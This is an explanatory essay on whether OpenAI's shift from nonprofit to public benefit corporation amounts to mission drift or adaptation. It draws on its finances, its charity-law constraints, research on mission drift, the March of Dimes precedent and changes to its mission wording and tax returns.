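# OpenAI's Trajectory: Mission Drift or Mission Adaptation?

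## What was OpenAI founded to do, and what is it now?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company on paper. The company sells subscriptions, advertising and business software, loses billions of dollars a quarter, and plans to list its shares on the stock market.

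Some people who have followed this history see mission drift, meaning that OpenAI has moved away from its founding purpose in practice. Others see mission adaptation, meaning that it has changed its methods, structure or strategy but that these still serve that purpose.

### The founding purpose

The engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as co-chairs. In the announcement, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, they said they wanted to develop AI in whatever way would do the most good for all people, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wanted this freedom because they thought researchers who owed nobody a profit could pay more attention to how their work affected people.

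The rival they had in mind was Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit with Musk illustrate their concern. In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10%, given its resources. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which neural networks run, while OpenAI had 600. If a lab like that built AGI, one company, answerable to its shareholders, would decide when to release it, who could use it and on what terms. As a remedy, Altman had proposed in a November 2015 email that the nonprofit's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

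OpenAI selected and redacted the emails to rebut Musk, so they are a partial record. They do show that the fear of a single controller was not limited to Google. OpenAI says the other founders rejected Musk's terms for a for-profit company in 2017 because giving one man unilateral control would also have gone against the mission.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

A charity in the United States is a nonprofit organisation with a public purpose, such as science or education, and an exemption from income tax. It may charge for what it produces, run a surplus, pay competitive salaries and own companies. But it has no shareholders, and it may not pass its surplus to founders, directors or anyone else as private gain. It must use its assets for its purpose, and if it sells them, it must get a fair price and spend the proceeds on the same purpose. State attorneys general enforce these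 rules on the public's behalf. OpenAI answers to those of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

A charity has no shares to sell, so it can raise money only through gifts, loans and its own earnings. For its first few years, OpenAI relied on donations, along with credits and discounts from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to a history in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. OpenAI says its leaders had concluded by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for compute, the hardware and running time used to train and run AI models. Talks with Musk about a for-profit arm failed, and he left the board in February 2018.

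In March 2019 OpenAI created what it called a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. In its announcement, OpenAI said it needed to invest billions in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. According to ProMarket, the limit was 100 times the sum invested, so a backer who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The company had no obligation to pursue profit or to pay its investors anything. It raised a little over $100 million at first, and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

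ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and turned OpenAI from a research lab into a consumer business. Microsoft promised a further $10 billion in 2023. That November, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, and reinstated him days later after investors pressured it and staff threatened to resign en masse. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its public purpose.

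In December 2024 the board published a plan for a new structure. OpenAI (2024) argued in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that a successful business would leave the nonprofit well funded and better able to serve the mission. The nonprofit would have given up control of the business and kept a minority stake. Former employees, academics and civic leaders objected in an open letter to the two attorneys general. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but that the profit caps would still go. Altman said the caps had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did in a field with many strong companies.

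On 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC). Board chair Bret Taylor announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

A PBC is a for-profit company that can sell ordinary shares but whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. This duty is loose. According to ProMarket, management decides how to pursue the public benefit and how to measure success. Under Delaware law, sufficiently large shareholders can sue over the balance, but the people who are supposed to benefit cannot. OpenAI Group differs from most PBCs in its controlling owner, the Foundation, which appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

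| | Nonprofit, 2015–2019 | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | PBC, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The OpenAI Foundation, through its power to appoint the company's directors |
| Where capital comes from | Donors | Investors, who buy a limited claim on profits | Investors, who buy ordinary shares |
| Ceiling on investors' returns | No returns at all | 100 times the sum invested | None |
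| What the nonprofit receives | Everything | Everything above the caps | The gains on its own shares, 26% of the total at the outset |
| Duty of the people in charge | The charitable purpose | The charitable purpose, ahead of profit | A balance between shareholders' returns and the public benefit |

The second and third structures might not differ much for a moderately successful company. The difference matters if AGI produces unprecedented wealth, which is the case the founders were thinking about. Everything above the caps would have gone to the charity, whereas shareholders, including the Foundation, would now divide that wealth in proportion to their holdings.

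### OpenAI in December 2026

OpenAI's valuation has risen quickly. The October 2025 restructuring valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies roughly $500 billion for the whole company. A $122 billion funding round in March 2026 raised the valuation to $852 billion. According to Bloomberg's sources, investors wired another $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Such a valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, so it is a poor guide to how much money the company has.

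OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, excluding the stock it gives its staff. Including that stock, the quarterly loss was about $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Its rival Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, had revenue of nearly $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, although the two companies count sales through partners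 differently.

As a private company, OpenAI need not publish accounts, so all of its numbers reached the public through journalists and investors and deserve some caution. In October it put its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) noted that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier.

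The spending is mostly on compute. By July 2026 OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to a count by The Information that Deutscher cites. Its staff grew from 55 people in July 2017 to several thousand by 2025. In October 2025, Altman said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week.

A company with such commitments needs to raise large sums repeatedly, and a stock-market listing is the obvious way to do it. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reported that the company had not settled on a date and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying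 that the company's work on safety and alignment made this an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026).

OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it wanted to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and on 1 December that smaller round was still open. Weak demand may have contributed to the delay, but it may not be the only cause, since Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing before the shortfall became public.

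### Two readings of the same history

The case for adaptation rests largely on what OpenAI learned after its founding. In a letter to employees released with the May 2025 announcement, Altman wrote that the founders had no detailed idea of how to accomplish the mission and "did not contemplate products, a business model". They later found that people wanted to use AI directly, for medical advice, study and work, and that supplying everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. On this view, ChatGPT delivers the benefit the founders promised, and investors' capital makes it possible to offer it so widely. A lab that continued to rely on donations would, by the same argument, have kept its original form but had little say in how AGI arrived. Taylor adds that the charity also gains, because its shares rise in value with the company and pay for its philanthropic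 work.

Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, has asked whether OpenAI's founding purpose can survive the "enormous incentives and pressure" to enrich employees and investors. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned in December 2024 that a rich nonprofit on the side could give the business too much leeway to become a "normal company". He argued that the mission has to govern product decisions such as pricing and safety measures, and that grants cannot substitute for this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The economist Luigi Zingales and the other signatories of Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general how governance safeguards that Altman told Congress in 2023 were important to the mission had become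 obstacles to it by 2024.

OpenAI later partly withdrew the plan that these critics objected to. In their *November update*, the Not For Private Gain campaigners acknowledged that the Foundation can approve or block safety decisions and can halt the release of a model. They thought that how OpenAI uses the new structure might matter more than the structure's legal terms. Musk's lawsuit does not settle the matter, because it failed in May 2026 on the grounds that he had filed too late.

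Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the Foundation's directors really use their powers and what OpenAI's leaders have done when safety and revenue conflicted. Documents and conduct can settle these questions, at least in principle. The rest is about what would have happened had OpenAI chosen differently. Someone who believes that a donor-funded lab would have become irrelevant while Google built AGI alone will excuse much of OpenAI's commercial activity. Others can accept every date and figure above and still conclude that the charity drifted from its mission, because they believe that such a lab could have done valuable work or that OpenAI's own products sped up the race.

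## How can mission drift be told from a change of means?

Judging whether OpenAI drifted requires a standard to compare its record with. Organisations often keep their purpose when they change their methods, and some abandon it with little change to their methods or slogans.

Most research on mission drift concerns social enterprises, which are businesses that try to solve a social problem. A common example is microfinance, the lending of small sums to poor people. In 2011 Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, accused several microfinance organisations of drifting towards profit. The economists Armendáriz and Szafarz had already suggested growth in loan size as a sign of drift. Larger loans tend to go to wealthier clients, so a lender can keep lending under the same mission statement while it stops serving the people it set out to help.

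Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019), in *Anchors Aweigh*, recount this debate and offer a general theory. They define mission drift as a perceived break between an organisation's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders think is central and distinctive about it. They argue that outsiders judge separately whether an organisation is authentic (true to its image) and whether it is responsive (in step with its surroundings). The video rental chain Blockbuster looked authentic but unresponsive because it stayed faithful to its shops and didn't rent DVDs online until 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded. Grimes and colleagues conclude that drift can sometimes help an organisation.

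Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) object in their reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, that defining drift by perception blurs it with deliberate strategic change. Earlier researchers had treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect. Under a perception-based definition, a company could also cure its drift through good public relations. The question about OpenAI is what it pursues, and outsiders' impressions are at most evidence about that.

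### How organisations lose their purpose

The oldest explanation is goal displacement, in which a means gradually becomes an end. Blau, Perrow and colleagues trace the idea in *Organizations* to Robert Michels, who studied German socialist parties and unions in 1911. Michels argued that a party needs central control and a professional staff to win elections. As its leaders gain experience and win victories, they become almost indispensable. They need a strong organisation to carry out their radical programme, so they work to protect the organisation, and eventually they moderate the programme to pacify powerful opponents. They can defend each step as a service to the cause. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process among officials, who come to value rules for their own sake.

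When new goals displace an organization's original ones, they often serve employees' interests, according to the reference entry *goals-displacement*. But displacement is not inevitable. Blau and colleagues cite the International Typographical Union, a printers' union that stayed democratic. Its two internal parties, strong local branches and many members' clubs gave rivals a base from which to challenge the leaders.

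A similar worry could apply to OpenAI. A lab may need to build some of the most capable models to influence how AGI arrives. Staying at the frontier takes money and talent, and after some years the lab might decide most questions solely by what helps it stay there, even if everyone involved still believes in the mission.

Dependence on funders can also lead to mission drift. Grimes and colleagues propose that organisations with few resources of their own shift their attention to whoever controls the money, and that this changes their core, meaning what they offer, whom they serve and how they attract resources. They also expect core changes in organisations with plentiful money, because it encourages undisciplined experiments. America Online, for example, used its inflated share price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. They expect organisations with about as much as they need to change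 mostly at the edges. The paper illustrates these theoretical propositions with cases but does not test them on data. Still, OpenAI has certainly faced pressure from funders. Chan Loui notes that under the terms of its $40 billion funding round of April 2025, OpenAI might have to return $20 billion if its for-profit arm did not restructure by the end of the year.

Organisations that both trade and serve a cause face a more permanent difficulty. In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) call these organisations hybrids and describe them as accountable for both financial and social performance, and to several groups with a strong claim on them, such as investors and beneficiaries. The three researchers see the board as central to ranking these claims and preventing drift.

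Wolf and Mair (2019) distinguish differentiated hybrids, which run commercial and social activities side by side, from integrated hybrids, which pursue both aims through a single activity. OpenAI has elements of each. The Foundation's grants are a separate social activity, while ChatGPT is supposed to earn revenue and benefit its users at the same time.

Drift is harder to identify in the integrated case. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues give the example of a nanotechnology start-up that spends more on basic science, which may mean it is neglecting its commercial goal or investing in future products. Observers must decide whether to accept the company's account of how its goals fit together. OpenAI's account is roughly that revenue pays for compute, compute leads to AGI, and a lab that builds AGI can make sure everyone benefits. Anyone who rejects one of those links will see drift in what OpenAI's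 leaders consider progress.

### Purpose in charity law

Under charity law, a charity can generally change its activities as long as they serve its stated purpose. To change that purpose, at least for assets it already holds, it needs a court's approval, and the state attorney general must take part in the case. According to Chan Loui, the court should apply a doctrine called cy pres. This doctrine permits a new purpose only if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the assets must then go to charitable purposes that reasonably approximate the original.

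Chan Loui applied these conditions to the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit as a grant-maker. OpenAI's purpose had not become unlawful, impossible or wasteful, but management could argue that the purpose had become impracticable because investors would not supply enough capital while the nonprofit stayed in charge. Critics answered that OpenAI could pursue AGI more slowly, because its purpose does not require it to build AGI first.

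On Chan Loui's reading, OpenAI held that the doctrine did not apply because the restructuring changed the nonprofit's activities and not its purpose. The nonprofit would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits on good causes. Chan Loui considers this plausible for a charity with a general charitable purpose, but not for one whose main activity was to oversee the development of AGI. On this view, control over the technology was part of the purpose, so grant-making could not replace it.

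This argument was directed at a plan that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the legal question is narrower than the question of drift. A charity might keep the same stated purpose for decades, and so never need a court's permission to change it, while its directors devote most of their attention to something else.

### The polio charity that ran out of polio

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, publicly changed its goal. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1938 to "lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio. It had 3,100 local chapters, raised small sums from tens of millions of Americans, and paid for patient care and research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In 1952 the United States had nearly 58,000 polio cases. After the vaccine was introduced, new cases fell to fewer than 1,000 by 1962, according to Time.

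The Columbia University researcher David Sills wrote about the March of Dimes' supporters in *The Volunteers* (1957), when victory over polio was in sight. The charity had to ask what becomes of volunteers' energy and devotion when they have done their job, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the charity's leaders answered.

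Planning began in 1953, two years before the vaccine's success was announced. Gallup surveyed 2,000 Americans about the charity and other health problems, and Columbia researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. Melvin Glasser, who led the planning, drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One essential criterion was that the problem threaten people in every region and class, so that the charity could keep relying on small gifts. The leaders considered causes including old age and mental illness, then settled on arthritis and birth defects, which also crippled children and suited the charity's expertise.

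Its president, Basil O'Connor, announced the change at a televised press conference in July 1958, so donors heard about it before the next collection. In December a caption in the Ann Arbor News (1958) listed arthritis, birth diseases and other new causes alongside polio relief. Many people evidently preferred the old cause or thought the work was over. Annual contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, fell for ten years and did not return to that level until the 1980s. They began to recover in 1965, after the charity gave up arthritis and concentrated on birth defects.

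The charity's motives were mixed, and it did not keep all its promises. O'Connor said it would be a "criminal disservice" to close such a capable organisation, which is close to the attitude Michels described. He had also pledged to keep paying for polio patients' care, and in a January 1960 column Eleanor Roosevelt assured readers that donations would still pay for it (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project, 1960). O'Connor ended the programme that same year because chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million.

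Even so, it would be odd to accuse the charity of mission drift. It replaced its original purpose because that purpose was nearly complete, which anyone could check in the case numbers, and donors who disliked the new purpose could stop giving. OpenAI does not say that its mission is complete, so it cannot use the same defence and has to argue that its mission has not changed.

### Five tests

The five tests below draw on this literature, but they are a synthesis, and none of the authors above proposes them as a set.

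| Test | Evidence for drift | Evidence against drift |
|---|---|---|
| Did the end change, or only the means? | Decisions make sense only in light of another goal, such as growth | New activities serve the original purpose, and leaders drop those that stop serving it |
| Was the change necessary? | Workable alternatives existed, and leaders ignored them | The old method could not have worked, for reasons outsiders can check |
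| Did the safeguards survive? | People who could enforce the mission lost their powers or do not dare to use them | They kept their powers, or gained equivalent ones, and use them |
| Who gains? | Insiders and investors gain at the expense of the intended beneficiaries | The intended beneficiaries gain, and limits apply to everyone else |
| Does the organisation still accept losses for the mission? | Revenue or growth wins whenever it conflicts with the mission | Leaders give up revenue, speed or market position at a real cost |

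Official statements are weak evidence of whether a mission has drifted, since goal displacement does not require anyone to renounce the old goal. A better indicator is a measure that would change if the organisation had begun to serve different people, such as the size of a microfinance lender's loans. Many actions are consistent with both mission drift and a change of means. For example, a lab would buy a lot of compute whether it wanted AGI to go well or wanted to dominate the market.

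One test, similar to the legal condition of impracticability, is whether the change was necessary. The answer depends on what it was necessary for. Billions of dollars may be necessary to lead the race to AGI, but not to do useful research on its safety. Needing investors also does not justify every concession to them. And a widely accepted claim of necessity may still be wrong. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues report that Yunus's criticism of microfinance receded once others argued that lenders needed public capital to reach enough poor people. This shows that the argument persuaded people, but not that the capital reached the poor.

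The printers' union and the work of Ebrahim and colleagues both suggest that a mission lasts longer when someone has the power to defend it. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues add that groups with different values can help protect a mission, because each resists the dominance of the others. Formal powers are fairly easy to establish from documents, but their use is harder to interpret, since a board that never intervenes may be timid or may have had no reason to object.

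*Gains.* People who stand to profit from a change are poor judges of whether it was necessary. The more they gain, the more outside evidence their answers to the other questions need. Private gain proves little by itself, because a charity may pay well to attract good people, and investors who take risks expect a return.

The most informative test is usually whether an organisation accepts losses for the sake of its mission, because drift and adaptation look the same until money and mission conflict. *Beyond shareholder value maximization* (Battilana et al., 2022) cites earlier research that found trade-offs between financial and social aims to be "the rule rather than the exception" in companies with a dual purpose. A long record without any visible sacrifice would therefore be suspicious. The polio charity made a sacrifice in 1964, when it handed its arthritis work to a reconstituted Arthritis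 Foundation. OpenAI promised a much larger one in its Charter's stop-and-assist clause, under which it would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Outsiders may not see the full record, because companies tend to publicise the sacrifices they make and keep quiet about those they decline to make.

### Vague missions and new knowledge

These tests work best when the mission is specific. A lender's promise to serve the poor can be checked against who its borrowers are, and a polio charity can count polio cases. "Benefit humanity" has no such measure, so drift from it is very hard to prove. Almost any useful product benefits some people, which lets OpenAI's defenders connect nearly everything it does to its mission. Critics can just as easily allege drift, because almost any product also harms someone or leaves a greater need unmet.

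Organisations sometimes make their missions vaguer to accommodate a change. Grimes and colleagues call this abstracting, and their examples include Apple Computer and Tesla Motors, which shortened their names as they moved into new markets. The polio charity did something similar in 1958, when it described itself as a "flexible force" in health. Baghdady and Maddock point out that this description set no limits on what it could pursue. OpenAI had less need to do this because its mission was broad from the beginning.

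One remedy is to judge OpenAI by the more specific commitments it attached to the mission, such as who would control the technology, how much investors could earn and when it would stop competing. Critics can point to these definite terms, although OpenAI has also reworded the mission itself over the years. But these commitments are also means. Someone who treats the profit caps or the nonprofit form as sacred may be making the mistake Merton found in officials who kept to the rules after losing sight of their purpose. A broken commitment is therefore a reason to ask OpenAI for an explanation, which may turn out to be a good one.

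The best reply to the charge of drift is that people may legitimately reinterpret a purpose as they learn more. The later history of the March of Dimes, which began as a polio charity, supports this. By its own account, its work on birth defects showed that they were closely linked to the medical and social circumstances of pregnancy. It moved into prenatal care and premature birth, and formally added prematurity to its mission in 2005. The charity would have served its purpose worse if it had ignored what researchers had learned about what harms babies.

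Altman's argument that the founders "did not contemplate products" has the same form, but it combines two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that AGI requires enormous amounts of compute, which outsiders can compare with what other labs have achieved and spent. The second is that selling AI products to the public is a good way to make AGI benefit everyone. This is partly a judgement about what counts as benefit, so experience with the technology cannot settle it alone. When the people who make that judgement also profit from it, there is a case for having someone without a stake review it, as a court does when a charity asks to change its purpose.

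## How has the wording of OpenAI's mission changed?

OpenAI has described its purpose differently in many documents since 2015, but it maintains that the purpose itself has not changed. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, it wrote that its charitable mission "has remained its North Star". The texts partly support this, because most of the edits concern how OpenAI would work. The edit that attracted the most attention, the removal of the word "safely" from a tax return, changed less than the headlines implied. But OpenAI has also stopped promising to share its work openly and saying that it wants AI's benefits spread evenly, and these changes are harder to dismiss as matters of method.

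### The texts and their legal force

OpenAI became a Delaware corporation on 8 December 2015, when it filed its certificate of incorporation, three days before it announced itself to the public. It later attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California. An attorney general can hold a charity's directors to the purpose clause in its certificate. Under OpenAI's clause, the corporation would fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, OpenAI would seek to open-source it "when applicable", and nobody was to gain privately. Another article irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to these purposes. The words "safe", "humanity" and "artificial general intelligence" do not appear in the certificate.

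The founders were more ambitious in the launch post, where they said they wanted their work on digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole". A blog post creates no duty by itself, but it can be evidence of what the founders meant. According to Not For Private Gain, courts in California and Delaware consider such evidence when the certificate's wording is ambiguous.

OpenAI's current mission statement, about AGI benefiting all of humanity, comes from its Charter. The Charter then adds, in a sentence OpenAI quotes less often, that OpenAI would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. On 23 April 2020 the nonprofit amended its certificate to make the Charter's first sentence its legal purpose. Under the bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017, only the directors voted on such amendments, so the people bound by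 the purpose also controlled its wording, subject to charity law.

Investors saw a slightly different version. A notice at the top of the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), part of the capped-profit structure, described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". It warned that this mission and the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

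Since October 2025 the business has had its own certificate of incorporation, whose third article adopts the nonprofit's mission as the company's public benefit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before changing that article. The mission carries less weight in the company's certificate than in the nonprofit's, where it is the whole purpose. The company's directors must balance it against shareholders' interests, except on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission.

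The Charter's legal status is unclear. OpenAI wrote it as a public pledge, and its agreement with California now requires the company to publish it as a description of the principles it will use to pursue the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Read strictly, though, the agreement requires OpenAI to publish the principles and only implies that it must follow them. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the concession but noted that the Charter's stop-and-assist clause would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate, which it is not. Almost a year later, Not for Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause.

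In the latest document, *Our principles* of 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) keeps the mission sentence and sets out a new list of principles. The Charter's four headings were broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Altman's five are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety no longer has its own heading, but the text still addresses it. Under empowerment, Altman accepts a responsibility to minimise harm and to err on the side of caution. Under resilience, he writes that OpenAI needs to "make safe systems", and expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. The new document has no equivalent of the Charter's declaration that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

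The stop-and-assist clause also has no counterpart in the new principles. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. This goes further than the evidence, because Altman did not withdraw the Charter and the company is still obliged to publish it. But Altman promised in the new principles to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The document does not explain how the new principles relate to the Charter.

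| Date | Text | Purpose as stated | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Nonprofit's certificate | Fund AI research, development and distribution for the public benefit | Binds the nonprofit |
| December 2015 | Launch post | Advance digital intelligence for humanity as a whole | None by itself |
| 2016–2023 | Form 990 descriptions | Five versions, all of which mention safe AI | Evidence for the tax authority |
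| April 2018 | Charter | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | A pledge, which the company must publish since October 2025 |
| April 2020 | Nonprofit's amended certificate | The Charter's sentence | Binds the nonprofit |
| April 2023 | Investor agreement | Ensure that safe AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity | A contract with investors |
| October 2025 | PBC's certificate | The same mission as the nonprofit's | Binds the company's directors, usually as one interest among several |
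| November 2025 | Form 990 for 2024 | The Charter's sentence | Evidence for the tax authority |
| April 2026 | *Our principles* | The Charter's sentence, with five new principles | None by itself |

### Nine tax returns

US charities briefly describe their "mission or most significant activities" on Form 990, the return they file each year with the tax authority. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and marked every edit. He points out that the description has legal weight because the authority can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. An officer also signs the return under penalty of perjury. Still, the charity's purpose is set by its certificate of incorporation, and a new description on the form doesn't amend the certificate.

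In its tax return for 2016, OpenAI copied the goal from its launch post, including the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It added that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to ensure that AI's benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It also said it was trying to build AI as part of a larger community and wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly along the way. OpenAI gave the same answer for 2017.

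OpenAI dropped the sentence about community and sharing from its return for 2018. In 2020 it made a minor change, shortening "humanity as a whole" to "humanity". The changes in the return for 2021 were more significant. The goal of advancing digital intelligence became a mission "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence", and AI that was "most likely to benefit" humanity became AI that "benefits" it. Instead of helping the world build safe AI technology, OpenAI now aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy" such technology itself. For 2022 it added the word "safely", making the mission to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". It changed nothing for 2023, and for 2024 it replaced the entire description with the Charter's sentence.

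The phrase about financial return stayed in five tax returns after 2018, even though in March 2019 OpenAI had set up a company to make money for investors. OpenAI could defend this because it had warned those investors that the company might never make a profit. That defence became much harder after the 2025 restructuring removed the profit caps. Altman signed the 2024 tax return less than three weeks later, on 17 November 2025. It omitted the phrase, which made the description more accurate.

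OpenAI has since filed its return for 2025. The New York Times obtained it and reported on 1 December 2026 that the Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes passages about assets and grants but not the mission description, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has edited the description again.

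### What the loss of "safely" means

The change in the 2024 return drew wide attention in February 2026, but some of the reporting was inaccurate. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported that every earlier return had included the word "safely". The article's own list of wordings shows the word only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. The list also contains six versions of the description, which means five changes rather than the six in the title. Even so, every return from 2016 to 2023 included the phrase "safe AI technology", so the 2024 return was the first in which OpenAI described its mission without mentioning safety.

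Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, one of the three researchers whose work on hybrid organisations stresses the role of boards, noticed the deletion. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* presents his argument that charities know the public can read these forms and use them to signal their missions. He concludes that by dropping both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, OpenAI signalled that profits now rank above the safety of its products. He adds that if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

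OpenAI's answer, in a passage that Gioino quotes, is that it "rephrased" its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by building safe AGI and sharing the benefits. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal", the company wrote. The dates support OpenAI here. The sentence in the tax return for 2024 was seven years old when Altman signed the return, and it had been the nonprofit's legal purpose since 2020, so OpenAI did not devise it for the restructuring. The purpose sentence in the certificate never contained the word "safely" during the years when the tax form did.

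The same filing, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, also mentions safety elsewhere. Its account of the year's work still uses the old wording, AI "that safely benefits humanity", and describes a new board committee on safety and security. If OpenAI had wanted to renounce safety, it would presumably have edited that page too. The inconsistency looks more like the result of someone replacing a long answer with a standard one.

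Ebrahim's practical point is stronger than his inference about motives, because an implied duty of safety is easier to dispute than an express one. The short sentence arguably implies safety, since AGI that causes a disaster does not benefit humanity. OpenAI (2024) explained the mission this way in March 2024, as "building safe and beneficial AGI" and helping to spread its benefits. But the tax return reproduces only the Charter's sentence on the mission and omits the next one, which contains the word "safe".

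Other documents fill some of this gap. The restructuring agreements contain express terms on safety, and Delaware's attorney general announced that OpenAI had accepted a structure "that requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025). Anyone who wanted to hold the boards to account would rely on those terms, which have more force than a tax form. But the terms don't define "safe", and under them the directors must decide such questions by referring to the mission, which doesn't define it either.

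### Openness

The retreat from openness is better evidence of a real change, because OpenAI once called openness part of its mission. In 2016 it told the tax authority that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission of OpenAI". It said it would publish its results on its website and release its software under open-source licences, while keeping ownership of its intellectual property, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI applied for its tax exemption that September and received it in November. In August 2017 it also told California's charity regulator that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly.

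In private, the founders had already agreed on a narrower meaning of openness. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He worried that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He thought sharing was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

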